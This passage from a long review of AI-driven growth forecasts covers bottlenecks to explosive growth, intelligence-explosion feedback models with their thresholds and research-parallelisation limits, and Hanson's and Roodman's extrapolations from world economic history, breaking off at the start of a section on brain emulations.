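Developers may also slow down even if no law requires it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if unreliable AI costs its owners more than it earns, slowing down is in their own interest and requires no international agreement. Firms might also keep people in charge of important decisions because they do not trust AI to make them. In the model, this is the same as not automating those tasks.

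### Services people want from people

Chess programs beat every human player, but audiences still pay to watch people play. Clancy expects similar preferences in live music, teaching, politics and the courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences are very unlikely (1% to 10%) to block explosive growth. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and set σ at 0.7 for consumers. Under their formula, output could then rise more than a thousandfold. Even with 25% of tasks and a σ of one third, it could rise eightfold.

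The list of such services may grow, as Hammond's example of baristas suggests, but the guess of 5% to 10% assumes that it is fixed. Machines can already pour coffee, yet customers in rich cities pay people many times an Indian wage to do it. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people might spend their extra income on services they never used to buy from a person. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not. They may be right, but that is a different forecast from one about world output.

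### Many small obstacles

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold back growth together, because he does not think any one of these obstacles would be enough alone. Regulation would slow one industry, missing data another, and the need for human contact a third. Industries that avoid all of these bottlenecks might improve explosively, but Baumol's cost disease would leave them with a small share of GDP.

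Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections separately, giving five a 10% to 33% chance of blocking explosive growth and the other four a 1% to 10% chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be between 9% and 57%. With a 20% chance for each of the first five and 5% for each of the other four, it would be about 27%, below their overall range of 33% to 66%.

They justify the higher range by arguing that the objections are correlated. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems, most bottlenecks can be worked around, so overcoming one makes the others less likely to limit growth. By the same reasoning, if intelligence is less useful than they expect, many of the bottlenecks will remain at once. Clancy suspects that intelligence is less useful than they expect, and he distrusts growth models this far outside past experience for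 the same reason. If intelligence could reliably predict how a new technology will transform the world, he would also expect it to be capable of transforming the world.

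## When automated research makes growth accelerate without limit

The forecasts of 30% growth assume that AI can do nearly all the work in the economy. Automating research might be enough by itself, because research determines how fast everything else improves, including AI. Davidson and colleagues modelled this feedback loop together with the wider economy and found that growth could become hyperbolic long before AI does most of the work. They estimate that automating about 20% of the research that improves computer chips would be enough.

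### Why a feedback loop is not enough

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But that depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do. With a fixed number of human researchers, a simple version of the research equation is

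dS/dt = S^(1−φ)

where φ again measures diminishing returns (papers on AI research usually write β). The growth rate of S is then S^(−φ). With φ at 0.5, better software does lead to more progress each year, so there is a feedback loop. Yet each doubling of S takes about 40% longer than the one before. With φ at zero, every doubling takes the same time. With φ at −0.5, each takes about 30% less time than the last, and S reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

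For research done by people, φ is almost always positive. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also enlarges the research workforce, so progress accelerates if λ/φ is above one. That ratio is the number of times a technology doubles when total research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so that inputs grow by 1%. The feedback loop continues as long as the system keeps reinvesting a tenth of its output, but growth may not accelerate. When input reaches 400 units, growth stays at 1% if output is 40 units, rises to 2% if output is 80, and falls to 0.75% if output is only 30.

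*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model with a delay between research and deployment. In this model, progress starts to amplify itself when the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research, regardless of how intelligent the AI is by then.

### Software, chips and general research together

Davidson and colleagues apply this reasoning to software research, computer hardware research and general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Better software and chips enlarge the AI workforce, which can do all three kinds of research. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. They put the strength of every link between technologies into a matrix. Growth is hyperbolic if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above one.

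If AI does only software and hardware research, the condition reduces to a sum:

f_S/φ_S + f_H/φ_H > 1

where f_S and f_H are the shares of software and hardware research that AI does. To see why, suppose the AI workforce doubles and λ is one. In a field where AI does a share f of the research, total research effort rises by a factor of 2^f, which is enough for the technology to double f/φ times. The size of the workforce is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so the doublings add up. If they come to more than one, the workforce more than doubles again.

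Their estimates of φ are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, the last equivalent to the economy-wide ratio of 0.32. Each time a technology doubles, keeping it improving at the same rate therefore takes twice the research effort in software but only 15% more in hardware. The hardware figure is roughly consistent with the history of Moore's law, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Chips have doubled in density about twenty times since then, and twenty increases of 15% multiply the number of researchers by about 16.

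| What AI does | Software's contribution | Hardware's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 13% of the work in every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.78, before the rest of the economy |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25, before the rest of the economy |

With 13% automation everywhere, the missing 0.2 or so comes from the rest of the economy, where AI raises output and part of the extra output goes into more chips and research. A simulation of the case in the last row, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years.

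Hardware contributes most of the total in the first three rows, so the thresholds depend heavily on hardware's φ of 0.2, which implies that chip technology doubles five times for each doubling of research. Forethought starts from the same figure but notes that it covers all inputs to hardware research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, AI that replaces only the thinking gets about three doublings. At three doublings, AI would have to do 33% of hardware research instead of 20%, or 25% of software and hardware research instead of 17%. Forethought then doubles the figure of three because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, and cuts the result to about four because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

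The simulation depends more on software. Estimates of the number of doublings in software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, and Forethought cites 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for AI. At 0.5, fully automating software research and automating 5% elsewhere would bring the sum to only 0.75 before the small contribution from the rest of the economy, so there would be no singularity.

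Forethought roughly estimates the chance of accelerating progress at 50% from the software loop alone, 75% from software and chip design together, and 90% if robots also build the chip factories. These odds leave aside any human decision to slow progress down.

### From the condition to a forecast

Meeting this condition, like meeting Erdil and Besiroglu's, does not determine when growth will be fast. Suppose chip performance doubles every two years, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. If AI does 21% of the hardware research, just above the threshold, the equation takes almost 290 years to reach infinity. At 30% it takes 29 years, and at 100% less than four. The six-year result therefore depends on the speeds in the simulation as well as on the condition.

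Faster progress in AI also need not appear in GDP. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms, which are all the self-improvement loop needs, from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve very fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while barely improving at managing a building site. An AI company could buy more chips with its own revenue or investors' money, so even a loop that needs funding could speed up without much change in national output. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could later lead to broader abilities, for instance if AI discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

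They also expect some accelerations to be short. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and automated research cuts the computing one of them needs to almost nothing. Total computing use falls by about half, and further progress has to come from the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

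### Bottlenecks within research

The arithmetic in the table assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between research tasks, so a very large AI workforce doing 20% of hardware research can make up for a shortage of people to do the other 80%. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and Davidson and colleagues' result would hold only if AI kept taking over those tasks fast enough.

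Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that is in a model of AI research with a fixed number of people and computers. If people must do a share h of research tasks, research output can reach at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could achieve alone. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about automating most tasks puts the same ceiling on total output. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, halving h raises the ceiling almost sixfold. With σ at 0.3, halving h raises it only 2.7-fold.

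Progress accelerates indefinitely if the ceiling and the amount of research AI could do on the available computers both more than double each time total research effort doubles. Both are needed because AI that only becomes more efficient is eventually limited by the tasks it cannot do, while AI that only becomes more capable takes over those tasks but has to spread the same computing power over more of them. Progress can accelerate indefinitely even if people always do some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

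Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for the ceiling and 1.07 for AI's efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the second only barely does. The first estimate combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with an assumption about how many research tasks take people that long. With σ at 0.3 and nothing else changed, the first estimate would be about 1.9, still above one.

His model leaves out computing for experiments, which could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and most of the rest to experiments. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than a company can test them, adding more researchers will not help much. Many algorithmic improvements also seem to work best in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms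 stop helping beyond some point unless the computing used for training also grows. Software research alone would then stall, however much of it AI did.

### Research that cannot be done in parallel

Most models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If every available engineer worked on raising a robot factory's productivity, they still could not double it in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Setting λ below one makes each extra researcher less useful, but in the model enough of them could still double productivity in ten minutes.

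AI research has similar limits. A training run is partly a sequence of calculations, each using the result of the one before. A company can do more runs at once with more chips, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to combine what they find and avoid repeating one another's work.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of a production line or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, either the supply of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves slower than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth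 accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot keep raising it.

Past data do little to show which of these cases is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress, so estimates such as a φ of 1 for software come from a period when the other limit rarely mattered. In his model, low enough estimates of the returns to research still rule out an explosion, but high ones no longer guarantee it.

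Trammell nevertheless expects automated research to produce explosive growth, probably after a large one-time improvement in coordination. Automated researchers can share code and records of experiments without years of training. But their similarity is a weakness, at least for now. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents stop helping.

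### The time one trip round the loop takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord questions whether the loop could produce a singularity. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, so that a slightly better AI instantly does slightly better research. In practice, developers must finish an improved system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one cycle of the loop the "generation time".

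If the generation time has a minimum, however small, only a finite number of trips can take place before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so AI cannot reach infinity by that date, no matter how fast the improvements grow. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, AI that doubles computing speed also doubles its own speed of thought. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years.

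When the generation time shrinks like this, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and adding the same amount on every trip is enough to produce a singularity. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, AI might still improve faster and faster, but without a singularity. For example, suppose each improvement is proportional to the square of the current level. In the continuous equation, the level reaches infinity at a finite date, but with a fixed time per trip it grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

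Even in a continuous model, growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A · log A, which could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. A rise in growth rates from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% therefore does not imply that a singularity is coming. No one can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period without assuming the shape of the rest of the curve.

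Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement must take. A round takes seconds if the AI only rewrites the software tools around itself, months if researchers redesign its training, and decades if they replace the machines that print chips. The quick rounds change only a small part of the system, and the improvements available there probably run out soon. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replaced people in research, then settle at a much higher exponential rate, and finally slow as AI approached some limit.

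This is a serious problem for the date in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Hardware contributes a lot for each percent of automation, but new generations of chips take a long time to design and produce. If chip performance kept doubling every two years, it would double only three times in six years. Software would then have to provide most of the early acceleration, and its returns are much closer to the threshold.

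It is less of a problem if explosive growth just means a high growth rate. If AI software doubled in efficiency on every trip and a trip never took less than three months, it could still become 16 times as efficient every year. Ord himself warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

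Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

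They compare this with progress since February 2025. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In the later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff's estimate is likely too high and their own work is only one input to research.

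Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. Their 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain had come during the last 8 points, the rate over those points would have been about 17%, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. In one recent estimate they list, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, and the present loop would pass it. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, a figure they cite for small models, the threshold would be about 42%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster but algorithms are not improving faster,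 the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

A later paper, *TasteVal* (2026), suggests that their method misses part of the effect. The paper measures how well AI chooses experiments, a skill researchers call taste. Better choices make each unit of experimental computing more productive, and *TasteVal* estimates that this gain now doubles with every 4.6 points on the ECI. That is almost exactly the pace the loop needs, but it would apply in full only in a laboratory where AI directed every experiment and nearly all spending went on experiments. The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress after AI has taken over all programming. With the *TasteVal* estimate, better taste alone produces a singularity in 88% of the model's runs, up from 51%. This result assumes that taste keeps improving at the same rate and that the kinds of taste *TasteVal* did not measure do not hold it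 back.

Tadepalli's results are less one-sided, with progress accelerating indefinitely in 49% of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Progress accelerates indefinitely in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects how poorly anyone can measure it. AI companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing how much computing power they use to train new models.

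Companies could also weaken the loop by using some of their AI workforce for other things, such as safety research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that diverting a constant share only delays a singularity. With λ at one, diverting half the workforce doubles the time it takes. Preventing one requires diverting a growing share. The paper's central estimates imply that AI capability doubles about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. To keep growth exponential at that rate, companies would have to divert 47% of the workforce when AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

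## Extrapolating from past growth: Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve

The feedback loop in models of automated research may have a precedent in an older loop, in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. Some forecasters therefore set aside assumptions about AI and extrapolate from the record of world output over thousands of years. Robin Hanson sees a few eras of steady growth in that record and expects another, in which output doubles within weeks or months. David Roodman fits a single accelerating curve to the same record, on which output becomes infinite around 2047.

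### The record and its gaps

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compiles estimates of world output from 1 million BCE to 2019. The growth rates below follow from its figures.

| Period | Output at the end, billions of 1990 dollars | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
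| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 13,751 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970–2000 | 36,806 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2000–2019 | 73,600 | 3.7% | 19 years |

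Growth in the 1950s and 1960s was about a thousand times faster than in the first row. The rise was uneven. Growth slowed in the first millennium CE, between 1913 and 1950, and again after 1970.

Most of the figures from 1500 onwards rely on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier dates, Roodman multiplies estimated population by estimated income per person, and both estimates are weak. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of the work for Open Philanthropy, notes that Rome and ancient China held censuses. Elsewhere, scholars had to use indirect evidence, such as how many people a given kind of farming could support. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. A database built for climate research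 puts the possible error at 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

Incomes are even harder to estimate. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person up to 10,000 BCE, roughly subsistence. Between then and 1500 he has Maddison's estimates for only two dates, 1 CE and 1000 CE, and he fills the gaps by assuming that incomes rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person dropping slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. The economist Brad De Long instead based his estimates on how incomes and population growth moved together after 1820. His estimates of income rise by about a fifth during the first millennium CE, while Maddison's fall slightly.

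Only a handful of data points exist for the period before 10,000 BCE. One that Hanson uses, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the land area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million, and when he asked Weiss about it, Weiss readily assumed that the mistake was his own. The error may not matter much for the average growth rate. Hanson's data imply that output doubled about every 224,000 years in this period, and Roodman's, which use older estimates, imply about every 200,000.

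### Hanson's eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000), Hanson models world output as a combination of several quantities, each growing at a constant rate. A fast-growing quantity starts out too small to notice, then overtakes the others and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson's preferred version has three such quantities and allows each transition to be sharp or gradual. He also includes the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

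| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Growth in output during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | not applicable |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | over 590-fold so far |

Hanson then assumes that the next era will bring a speed-up similar to one of these three. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 330 weeks, and dividing it by 144, 152 or 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

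Hanson's preferred fit gives the present era a doubling time of 6.3 years, faster than world output has ever doubled, because it treats industrialisation as a slow transition that was only half complete in 2020. His other fit, a plain sum of four quantities, gives a more familiar 15 years. But it needs an extra era between 1730 and 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret. The speed-ups in this version are 148, 267, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be about five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years, depending on which speed-up is repeated. Rounding the doubling times of the three economic eras to 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years gives speed-ups of 250 and 67, and a next doubling time of three weeks or nearly three months.

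Whether the next economy doubles in weeks or in years therefore depends partly on whether the industrial revolution was one transition or two. Hanson's preferred forecast rests on only three speed-ups, and one of those compares foragers' output with the size of animal brains, which he says are not directly comparable. Without that comparison, only two speed-ups remain, and their similarity is weak evidence that the next will resemble them. Hanson called the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise", but in the abstract of the final version he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He had earlier estimated a doubling time of between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998).

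The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era multiplied output by as much as foraging or farming did, the next era should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the era of brain growth instead gives 2072. Hanson also counts doublings differently, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Growth since 2000 has been slower than his preferred fit implies. The fit gives growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.7% in 2020, while Roodman's figures give 3.7% for the period. De Long's series, which Hanson used, seems to include an allowance for better products that would add about 0.7 points, bringing growth to only 4.4%. The four-part sum comes closer, with output doubling every 15 years, or growing 4.7% a year.

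Hanson suggests that economies switch to faster growth because some ways of growing become possible only above a certain size, density or level of technology. The activity behind the next era might then already exist on a small scale, growing at the rate the whole economy will later reach. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. In 2000, Hanson's candidate for the next such activity was computer hardware, which doubled every one or two years. Elsewhere he argues that brain emulations would cause the next transition. He also warns that most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so a fast-growing industry is weak evidence of a new era.

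Total output might give little warning of a new era. In Hanson's illustration, an era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% (from 3% to about 3.2%, for example). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### One accelerating curve

Long before Hanson's paper, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot described population growth with an equation that has no separate eras:

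growth rate = s · Y^B

Here Y is the size of the population, or of the economy in later work, and s and B are constants. This is the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with B in place of c − 1. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant, whatever the size. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that size should affect growth because people affect one another, for instance by copying innovations or competing for land. If B is positive, the benefits of copying outweigh the harms of competition, and growth accelerates.

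They fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, written in October 2026, notes that the population is still finite a month before that date. On their curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Starting from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, the curve gives 6.1 billion in 1993, when there were actually 5.5 billion, and 12 billion in 2010, when there were 6.9 billion.

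In 1993, Michael Kremer extended the data back a million years and gave the curve an economic explanation. In his model, farm output is A · P^b, where A is the stock of ideas, P is the number of people, and b is below one because land is fixed. Better ideas raise incomes, but people then have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence. Population therefore grows at 1/(1 − b) times the growth rate of A. If every person has the same small chance of finding an idea that raises productivity by a given percentage, the growth rate of A is proportional to P. The population growth rate is then also proportional to P, so B equals one. Kremer's estimates of B from the data were 1.03 and 1.22.

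Output still reaches infinity in a finite time if B is smaller. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and rises with the square root of output, so that B is 0.5. Output then reaches infinity in 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by √2, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Successive doublings take 19.5 years, 13.8, 9.8, 6.9 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 19.5/(1 − 0.71), which is the same 67 years.

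### Roodman's random shocks

Earlier researchers generally fitted a fixed curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman lets shocks change the later path:

growth rate = s · Y^B − depreciation + random shock

A plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, while a lucky invention has the opposite effect. The model can therefore generate thousands of different histories from the same output in 10,000 BCE. In Roodman's preferred version, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. When the simulations start from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

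The shocks make the date uncertain, but output in the model still almost certainly becomes infinite. Starting from 2019, the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output accelerates in the same way but then collapses to zero.

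Uncertainty about ancient output has little effect on the year in which Roodman's model projects infinite output. Lowering all the historical figures, with the largest changes to the oldest, moves the median projection from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. Recent data matter more. When Roodman ends the series in 2000, the median is 2031, 16 years earlier than with data through 2019.

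For output to become infinite in 2047, growth would also have to jump back to a curve that it has fallen well below. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, the formula for the time remaining implies that growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5% a year. Actual growth was 3% to 3.7%, and starting from those rates, the same B gives a date between about 2068 and 2080.

The model does much worse when the data go back to 1 million BCE. It then implies that humanity, starting from the output of that time, had a 98% chance of never taking off. We may have been lucky, and if we hadn't been, nobody would be around to fit the model. Roodman thinks it at least as likely that the model leaves something out, such as the effect of language. The model also fails for output per person, which reaches infinity before 6600 BCE in the median simulated history. This is a serious weakness in a forecast for the present,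 because rising output per person now accounts for most of world growth.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output was about six times as large in 2009 as in 1960. With B at 0.55, growth should have become 2.7 times as fast, but it slowed. The blog essay *1960* (2019) plots how long output took to double throughout history. The points fall close to a straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they depart from it around 1960.

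The usual explanation is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that follows rising incomes and better technology. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020. In one account, by the economist Oded Galor, new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. World population grew by 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1970 but only 1.2% a year in the 2000s. Even in the United Nations' high projection, growth slows to 0.7% a year by 2100.

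Falling birth rates break the link in Kremer's loop from higher output to more people. This is a better explanation for why growth has not kept accelerating than for why it slowed in the 1970s. Output growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points between 1950–1970 and 1970–2000. Slower population growth directly accounts for only 0.2 points of that fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest.

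Several decades without acceleration fit Hanson's reading, in which growth within an era should be steady. The demographic transition matters more for what might end the era, because it makes another burst of population growth look like an unlikely cause.

This is a bigger problem for Roodman's single curve, whose past shape depended on higher output leading to more people. While that link is broken, there is little reason to expect growth to return to the curve. Davidson uses the historical record to argue that AI workers could restore the link. If he is right, the curve supports a forecast that depends on AI replacing workers, and the 2047 date has no special significance.

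Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. Standard models produce constant growth only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a constant rate. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. He therefore thinks the recent steadiness could be a temporary departure that has lasted a century or two. Diminishing returns to research would not rule this out. Bloom and colleagues estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, and converting their estimate to Roodman's model reduces B to about 0.15. Starting from 3% growth, output would then reach infinity in about 220 years. But this calculation assumes that extra output still increases every input, including the number of people.

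Andrey Korotayev accepts that simple hyperbolic curves describe the past remarkably well, but he interprets the date when they reach infinity as the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

### A smooth curve or a few revolutions?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tests the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, growth tended to rise with the size of the economy. He objects that the early figures are largely guesses and that a few separate revolutions may fit the data as well as a smooth curve.

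Roodman's own series supports both objections. Between 4000 and 1000 BCE, output grew almost eightfold, while the growth rate stayed near 0.07% a year in each millennium. With B at 0.55, the rate should have roughly doubled from the first of those millennia to the last. From 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, output doubled about every 920 years, very close to Hanson's figure for farming. This suggests an era of steady growth, but the data cannot settle how growth behaved in the Bronze Age. The population estimates are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals, so close to regular doubling that they may reflect a rule of thumb.

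In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel's paper mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to output (B = 1) but sometimes treats any positive B as the hypothesis. In Roodman's model, any positive B makes output reach infinity in finite time, and he estimates B at 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't settle whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, because a curve fitted to a few jumps to faster growth would also have a positive B.

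Other readings of the data differ on how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with size, which is closer to Kremer's result than to Roodman's. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post responding to Garfinkel, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration.

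In Hanson's direct comparison, his three-era model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the three-era model because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. The extra numbers let it follow bends in the curve whatever caused them.

Evidence on TFP also favours growth in steps, but of a different kind from Hanson's. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, the pattern Hammond cited, and that this amount became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates the percentage growth rate therefore falls, whereas within each of Hanson's eras it stays the same. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that the additive pattern holds across countries and periods and matches professional forecasts.

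### Forecasting from 1750 and from 1950

Someone in 1750 who knew the growth rates of foraging and farming could have used Hanson's method to forecast the next era. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of four to six years. The fastest growth since then has doubled output in about 15 years, so the forecast would have overestimated growth, but it would have been far closer than assuming that farming growth would continue. The forecast date would have been much too late, since industry would have arrived around the year 3200 if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging.

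A smooth curve extrapolated from growth before 1700 would have underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. Output grew by 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700. With B at 0.55, growth would have reached only about 0.26% a year by 1890, when it was actually about 2%, and output would have become infinite around 2580. Roodman finds the same problem when he fits his model at each date using only earlier data. Output during the first century of the industrial revolution is repeatedly near the top of the predicted range.

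By 1950, industrial growth was well under way, and Hanson's eras gave better predictions. Using data only up to 1900, his sum of four quantities gives a 35-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, against 37-fold in De Long's series. His preferred version gives 22-fold, because it puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Both tests extend an era that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

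The smooth curve would have overpredicted growth after 1950, and the date when it reaches infinity would have depended heavily on the starting period. Growth between 1870 and 1913 implies infinite output around 1978, while the slower growth between 1913 and 1950 implies 2034. In Roodman's own test, output since 1960 falls lower and lower in the predicted range.

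## Hanson's emulation economy: output doubling every month

Growth stopped accelerating when higher output no longer led to more people, so another acceleration would need a new way to multiply workers. Hanson proposes the whole-brain emulation, or "em". In *The Age of Em* (2016) he predicts that ems will replace people in most jobs once ems are cheap, "within perhaps a century", and that world output will then double about once a month.

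### What an emulation requires

Hanson's economy would need more than good imitations of people. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory because it reproduces the processes inside the brain. This would matter to employers, since much of what a skilled worker knows isn't written down.

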